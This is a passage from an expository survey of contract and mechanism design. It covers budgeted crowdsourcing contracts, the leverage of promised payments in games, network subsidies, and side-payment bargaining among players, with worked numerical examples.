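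In some work on contracts, the budget limits something other than money. For example, *An Algorithm-to-Contract Framework without Demand Queries* (Doron-Arad, Shachnai and colleagues, 2025) limits the total size of the tasks, such as the hours they take when they must be finished by a deadline, but not the payments.

### Money set aside for bonuses that may never fall due

If each worker has a separate task and the principal can see each result, she can pay for each one separately. Feldman, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing*, with a budget that the principal may not exceed whatever the results. One of their examples is paying people to collect and check data for AI systems.

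Suppose careful work costs a worker 1 and gives an excellent result half the time, while careless work never does. A bonus of 2 for an excellent result is just enough to make care worthwhile. With a budget of 10, the principal can offer this bonus to at most five workers, because she would owe all 10 if they all succeeded. On average she pays 5 and gets 2.5 excellent results.

If she approaches workers one at a time, she can reuse the 2 reserved for any worker who fails. She can continue until she has five excellent results, which takes ten workers on average and costs the same 10.

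The best bonus also depends on how she hires. Suppose careful work gives an excellent result with probability 0.2 and a good one with probability 0.6, while careless work gives a good result with probability 0.3 and never an excellent one. The principal can make care worthwhile in two ways:

| | 5 for an excellent result only | 2 for a good or excellent result |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment to a careful worker | 1 | 1.6 |
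| Most she may owe one worker | 5 | 2 |
| Workers she can hire at once with 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Workers she can hire one at a time, on average | 10 | 6.25 |

The first contract is cheaper on average but ties up more money. It is better if the principal has time and many workers to approach, and the second is better if she has to hire everyone at once.

Finding the best plan is NP-hard even if every worker has only two levels of effort and two possible results. Feldman, Gkatzelis and colleagues give a fast method that guarantees a sixteenth of the best average value when the number of possible results is fixed, and almost a sixteenth when the number of effort levels is fixed. If neither is fixed, no fast method can guarantee any constant fraction unless P = NP. Their method sets the contracts and the order of workers in advance and skips any worker whose contract the remaining money no longer covers.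 Adapting the contracts along the way can do better, and in one of their examples the best plan with fixed contracts achieves at most five sixths of the value of an adaptive plan.

If a worker who makes no effort is certain to produce nothing, a simpler plan guarantees a sixth. Under this plan, the principal gives each worker the contract with the smallest maximum payment and decides only which workers to approach.

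### Budget balance

A hard budget lets the designer lose money up to a fixed limit. *Budget balance* instead requires that the payments the designer collects cover those the designer makes, so spending can be large if enough money comes in. *BROCADE* (2026) studies a broker who collects money from several principals and uses it to pay agents for hidden effort. Giving the principals a reason to report their values honestly can leave the broker short of money. Suppose two clients each value a job at 8 and it costs 10. If each pays only the part of the cost that the other's reported value does not cover, both have a reason to be honest, but each pays 10 − 8 = 2 and the broker is 6 short. The broker could instead charge each client 5 and cancel the job if either refuses. This balances the budget, but it cancels a job that the clients value at 9 and 4, even though their total value of 13 exceeds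 the cost. According to *BROCADE*, a broker who does not have to balance the budget can guarantee a fixed fraction of a demanding benchmark based on the principals' total value. If the budget must balance, contracts without randomness cannot guarantee any fraction of that benchmark, and with randomised contracts the loss grows with the size of the problem.

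## Whether the outcome is worth the payment, and who pays

A designer who can reach a target within the budget may still do better by promising the players nothing. Whether the target is worth the payment depends on how much the players' payoffs change, what they would have done without the promises, and whether the person paying is an outsider or one of the players.

### Leverage

Eidenbenz and colleagues define the *leverage* of a target as the gain in the players' total payoff that the designer brings about, minus what the designer pays. They calculate it cautiously. Without promises, they assume that the players reach the undominated outcome with the highest total. With promises, they assume the remaining outcome that is worst for the designer's balance:

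leverage(O) = max over V of min over z [U(z) − V(z)] − max over x U(x)

Here U is the players' total payoff from the game itself, and V is the designer's total payment. The outcomes z remain possible under the promises, and the outcomes x were undominated without the promises. If the result is negative, the designer does nothing and the leverage is zero.

Their example is the game of the two bank robbers, who face at most four years in prison. Each man's payoff is the number of those years he avoids.

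| | Partner stays silent | Partner testifies | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Testify** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Confess** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Testifying is dominant, so both men testify and save only 2 years between them. Their boss, Al Capone, promises each man money worth one year in prison if both stay silent, or two years if he stays silent while his partner testifies. Silence is now worth 4, 2 or 0 years, depending on what the partner does, and testifying is worth 4, 1 or 0, so both men stay silent. Together they save 6 years, which is 4 more than before. Capone pays the equivalent of 2 years, so the leverage is 2.

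A *malicious* designer wants the players to do badly. The malicious leverage is the players' lowest undominated total without promises, minus their new total, minus twice the payment. The payment counts twice because each unit paid makes the designer poorer by 1 and the players richer by 1. The police commander gets both men to confess without paying anything. Their total falls from 2 to 0, so his malicious leverage is 2.

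Suppose the commander instead wanted one man to testify and the other to confess. The men would again save nothing, but the commander would have to pay 1 to the one who confesses. They would be only 1 worse off than before, and he would have spent 1, so the malicious leverage is zero.

By the same accounting, Capone's payment should not count, because he loses 2 and his men gain 2, so the gang as a whole is better off by 4. Subtracting the payment once, as Eidenbenz and colleagues do, makes sense if the designer wants the men out of prison and does not care how much money they have.

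Both kinds of leverage are easy to compute for single outcomes because the cost formula gives the payment. For each player and each combination of the others' strategies, the algorithm finds the player's best available payoff m. It then adds 2Uᵢ(z) − m to the leverage of each outcome z and Uᵢ(z) − 2m to its malicious leverage, before adjusting for the original total. When both men stay silent, each contributes 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 to the leverage, and subtracting the original total of 2 from their combined 4 gives a leverage of 2.

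| Outcome | Players' total | Cost | Leverage | Malicious leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One silent, one testifies | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both testify | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One testifies, one confesses | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One silent, one confesses | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both confess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

### When only a set of outcomes is worth having

A designer who considers only single outcomes can miss a set of outcomes with positive leverage. Without promises, both players in the earlier coin game bet and get nothing. Any single pair of coins gives them a total of 7 but costs the designer 11, so its leverage is zero. Accepting all four pairs costs only 2, for a leverage of 5. If a winning coin pays 97 and a correct bet pays 99, the leverage of the set is 95, while that of each single pair is still zero.

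A malicious designer can also gain by targeting a set of outcomes when targeting any single one would be a loss. Suppose two players who both bet got 10 each instead of nothing. Getting them to show coins would then cut their total from 20 to 7. The malicious leverage of the set is 20 − 7 − 2 × 2 = 9, while each single pair would cost 11 and leave the designer worse off.

Computing the leverage of a set is at least as hard as computing its cost.

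### What would have happened anyway

Eidenbenz and colleagues state that the worst-case leverage is zero whenever the target contains an outcome that was already undominated. That outcome was no better than the best of the original undominated outcomes, and a payment can only reduce the net gain.

The argument holds only for an exact implementation, which has to keep the shared outcome possible. In other implementations, the designer can rule that outcome out. Suppose Capone's target is every outcome in which nobody confesses. It includes both men testifying, which was undominated before his promises, but the promises still leave silence as their only choice, so the leverage is 2. Eidenbenz and colleagues also define the leverage of a whole game as the leverage of the set of all its outcomes. That set always contains the undominated ones, so their theorem would give every game a leverage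 of zero.

The worst-case leverage is zero whenever the players could already have reached the best total with undominated strategies. In the congestion game, they could have done so by choosing different providers, which gives them 10 between them. A designer can guarantee this outcome without paying anything, but the worst-case leverage is still zero because it is calculated as if the players would have avoided a collision anyway.

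Eidenbenz and colleagues also define an average leverage, which, like the average cost, assumes that players choose at random. The four outcomes of the congestion game have totals of 6, 10, 10 and 4, an average of 7.5, so the free promises have a leverage of 2.5. If the players would otherwise have ended up in the worst outcome, the gain is 6. The same promises are therefore worth 0, 2.5 or 6, depending on how the players are assumed to behave without them.

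### Sharing channels without payments

Moscibroda and Schmid, in *On Mechanism Design Without Payments for Throughput Maximization*, apply leverage to a network in which each user picks one of several channels. Users on the same channel share its capacity equally, and none can use more than they demand. Moscibroda and Schmid measure the gain over the worst or the average undominated outcome, subtract the payment, and divide by the best possible total.

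In one example, two users with unlimited demand choose between channels of capacity 12 and 4. The larger channel is the dominant choice, since it gives a user 12 alone or 6 if shared, and the smaller one gives at most 4. Both users pick it, for a total of 12. If they used both channels the total would be 16, but the user on the smaller one would get 4 and could get 6 by moving, so the designer has to pay that user 2. The total rises by 4, so the gain after the payment is 2, an eighth of the best total.

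If the smaller channel had a capacity of only 1, the designer would have to pay 5 to raise the total by 1, so a designer should not always aim for the highest total.

These games always have an outcome that the designer can enforce without paying anything. If the users choose in turn and each takes the channel that is best for him at that point, nobody wants to move afterwards, so the result is an equilibrium. The designer's gain from enforcing an equilibrium depends on how badly the users would otherwise have done. Suppose ten users choose between a channel of capacity 100 and one of capacity 11. The small channel is undominated, because a user who expects the other nine to choose the large one would get 11 on the small channel and only 10 on the large one. All ten could therefore choose the small channel and share 11. Measured against such outcomes, the leverage soon becomes large as the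 number of users grows.

The average case is more informative. Suppose 100 users choose at random among 100 equal channels, each of which can serve one user fully. On average they occupy about 63 channels. One user on each channel is an equilibrium, so the designer can fill all 100 without paying anything, a gain of about 37 per cent of the best total. Moscibroda and Schmid give the limit of this gain as 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, but that is the share of capacity in use without promises. The gain is 1/e, about 0.37, which agrees with their simulations. The average leverage there mostly settled between 0.35 and 0.4.

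The gain shrinks when there are many more users than channels, because random choices then fill nearly every channel. When channels were unequal and demands were large, requiring the best total did much worse than using only outcomes that needed no payment, because the designer had to pay users to take the weakest channels.

### Subsidies as a share of the system

A payment can also be compared with the cost of the system it keeps stable. Augustine, Caragiannis, Fanelli and Kalaitzis ask how much an outsider must subsidise the links of a network for its users to keep to an efficient design.

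For example, ten households could connect to a telephone exchange in a chain, with the first household connected to the exchange, the second connected to the first, and so on. Each link costs 1, and the households that use a link split its cost equally. The last household uses all ten links and pays 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 = 2.93, but it could build its own line to the exchange for just over 1. It would therefore leave the chain, even though the chain is the cheapest way to connect everybody.

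The outsider gets the most effect by subsidising the links with the fewest users, starting at the far end, because most of the reduction then goes to the last household. Covering three links in full and 38 per cent of the fourth lowers the last household's share to 1, and no other household gains by leaving. This subsidy is 3.38, or 34 per cent of the network's cost. An outsider who can only pay for whole links must cover four, or 40 per cent of the cost.

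| Households | Partial subsidies allowed | Whole links only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 34% | 40% |
| 100 | 36.5% | 37% |

As the chain gets longer, the partial subsidy approaches 1/e of the cost, about 36.8 per cent. In the limit, the last household pays a total of 1 for the unsubsidised links.

Paying households directly would cost less than subsidising links. With ten households, the last one could save 1.93 by leaving, and the one before it could save 0.43 by sharing the last link and building the new line itself. The others would gain nothing by leaving, so the cost formula gives a total of 2.36, compared with 3.38 for subsidising links. A subsidised link also lowers the bills of neighbours who would have stayed without it.

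### When the payer is one of the players

An outside designer can only raise the players' payoffs. A player who promises money to another player also lowers his own payoff in some outcomes, so he can use a promise to tie his own hands. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate this with two drivers heading towards each other:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
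|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total payoff is 3, when only Player 1 swerves. But Player 1 can promise to pay Player 2 20 only in that outcome, which changes the payoffs there to −19 and 22. Going straight is now dominant for Player 1, so Player 2 swerves. Player 1 gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays, while the total falls from 3 to 2. A promise of 11 would have been enough.

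The harm to Player 2 can be arbitrarily large. If Player 2 got 1,000 instead of 2 when only Player 1 swerves, the same promise would make Player 2 lose the 1,000 and Player 1 gain 1. Player 1 wants the money and is indifferent to the harm, so he is not malicious in the sense of Eidenbenz and colleagues. Research on *internal implementation* covers this situation, in which the party who can make binding promises is also a player.

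### Players who promise each other money

Player 2 might be able to protect himself if he can make promises too. Since Ronald Coase (1960), economists have hoped that people who can make binding agreements at no cost will bargain their way to an efficient outcome. When money can change hands, an efficient outcome is one with the highest total payoff. Jackson and Wilkie test this idea with a two-stage model in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, final version 2005). All the players first simultaneously announce what they will pay one another in each outcome, then play the game with these promises in force. Everybody knows all the payoffs, and nobody can break a promise.

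In the main example, two people can each contribute to a public good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each person and the second is worth 3.

| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Player 1 does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Not contributing is dominant, so both get 0. Suppose each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. If both contribute, the payments cancel and each gets 2. A player who refuses while the other contributes gets 4 but has to pay 2, so he gains nothing by refusing. Contributing is now dominant for both, and the players seem to have solved the problem without an outsider.

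But these promises are not an equilibrium of the first stage. If Player 2 promises 2 for Player 1's contribution, Player 1 does better to promise Player 2 a payment of 1.10 for every contribution, including his own. The payoffs are then:

| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Player 1 does not** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 has handed back more than half of his own reward for contributing, so he no longer wants to contribute. Player 2 loses 1 by contributing alone but receives 1.10 for it, so he contributes. Player 1 gets 2.9 instead of 2, and the players' combined payoff falls from 4 to 3. Player 2 has the same incentive to rewrite the promises in his favour.

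Jackson and Wilkie generalise this using each player's *solo payoff*, the most he could secure if he were the only one who could make promises and the players then reached whichever equilibrium was worst for him. With two players, a pair of promises can be an equilibrium only if each player gets at least his solo payoff, because either player can cancel the other's promises by promising the same sums back, and then add promises of his own.

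In the example, each player's solo payoff is 3, because he can pay the other about 1 to contribute alone and keep the rest of his 4. For both to get 3, they would need a total of 6, but no outcome gives them more than 4 together. Jackson and Wilkie conclude that every equilibrium involves choosing promises at random and is inefficient.

The result depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their ranking. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a player can defect for 5 and pay the other 1 to cooperate, so the solo payoffs are 4 each. The players cannot sustain mutual cooperation, because it is worth only 6 in total, less than the two solo payoffs combined. If defecting against a cooperator gave 4 instead of 5, the solo payoffs would be 3 each and the players could sustain cooperation.

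Promises work well when only one side affects the other, as in Coase's case of a steel mill whose smoke harms a laundry. They can also help firms collude. Two firms that compete on price can each promise to pay the other half of the monopoly profit if they themselves undercut the monopoly price. A firm then gains nothing by undercutting, so both keep the price high, which is efficient for the firms and bad for their customers. If the firms choose quantities instead, collusion fails because each could pay the other to stay out of the market. For example, if the highest possible joint profit is 25, each firm's solo payoff is at least 20, so the joint profit can't give both firms their solo payoffs.

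### Bringing in a third party

Jackson and Wilkie find that promises do much less harm when there are three or more players. Every equilibrium of the original game then survives, and the players can support any outcome that leaves nobody worse off than some equilibrium does.

The difference lies in who can cancel a promise. If a player promises to pay 10 to each of two others should he break his word, either of them could release him only by giving him back 20 after receiving 10. With only one other player, that player could release him at no cost by returning the 10. Two people can therefore solve their problem by adding a bystander who has no part in the game but holds their promises, like the intermediary who keeps deposits, and nobody pays anything if everyone keeps their word.

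This arrangement fails if the bystander sides with one of the players, because the two can then cancel the other player's promise. Jackson and Wilkie note that coalitions of all but one player bring back much of the two-player problem.

Several earlier economists had found that people could achieve efficient contributions by promising to match one another's. Jackson and Wilkie reply that this work allowed only promises proportional to what others contributed. Once people can also promise payments that depend on their own contributions, as Player 1 does above, they have a reason to do so, and the result no longer holds. In *The Formation of Networks with Side Payments* (Bloch and Jackson, 2004), people pay one another to form links. If they can pay only for their own links, inefficient networks are often the only equilibrium.

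### Small promises in many rounds

Geffner and colleagues argue that the trouble comes from letting players change the game drastically in a single move. Their remedy is to let players promise only small sums at a time:

1. Every player announces promises, up to a fixed cap for each outcome. The money can go to another player or to nobody.
2. The promises become public and binding.
3. The players vote on whether to continue. If all agree, they return to the first step.
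4. If anyone refuses, they play the game with all the promises made so far.

They apply it to this game:

| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 picks B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to pick A, although they would get 7 in total if both picked B. If Player 1 could settle matters with one large promise, he would offer Player 2 about 1 for picking B, just enough to make B worthwhile if Player 2 expects him to pick B too. Player 2 would then end up with −2, worse than the 0 he started with.

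With a cap of 1 per round, Player 1 can promise 1 in each of six rounds, so that both picking B is worth 4 to him and 3 to Player 2. If Player 1 stops early, Player 2 ends the talks and both pick A, which gives Player 1 nothing. This threat is credible because both picking A remains an equilibrium after any promise within the cap. In the drivers example, one promise of 11 was enough to destroy an equilibrium.

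Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, this procedure can produce any division of the highest total that leaves every player better off than in a given equilibrium. Players may not reach such a result, because they may disagree about the division and inefficient equilibria remain. Geffner and colleagues reply that players could agree on a default split, and that the inefficient equilibria stay close to the original ones because anyone can stop after the first small round. The procedure requires every player to see all the promises and be able to veto continuing.

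### Who promises first

Jackson and Wilkie expected the order of the promises to matter little, as long as players could respond to one another's offers. However, the later paper *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players can sustain a certain type of efficient outcome more often when they make offers in turn than when they make them at the same time.

In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, Geffner (2026) studies an informed adviser and a person who has to act on the advice. Suppose a shopkeeper knows whether a product is sound or defective, and the customer knows only that the two are equally likely. The customer gains 4 by buying a sound product and loses 6 by buying a defective one, while the shopkeeper earns 3 from any sale. She would recommend the product either way, so the customer ignores her and does not buy. Now suppose she promises to pay him 6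 if the product he buys is defective, so that she would lose 3 by selling him one. She then recommends only sound products, the customer trusts her, and she never has to pay.

The guarantee can restore trust, but the players may end up in a different equilibrium. Geffner compares the best and worst equilibria under different rules. If only the adviser can make promises, or if she makes them first, the worst equilibrium has the same total as the best fixed action taken without advice. In the example, that action is always to buy, which yields an average total of 2, whereas a trusted recommendation would yield 3.5. In some games, no equilibrium is efficient when the adviser promises first.

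If the player who acts promises first, for instance by offering a technician a tip for a successful repair, an efficient equilibrium always exists, but the worst equilibrium can be worse than every equilibrium of the original game. Simultaneous promises have both defects, and can lead to a lower total payoff than every equilibrium of the game without promises, even when each player's promise is a strict best response to the other's.
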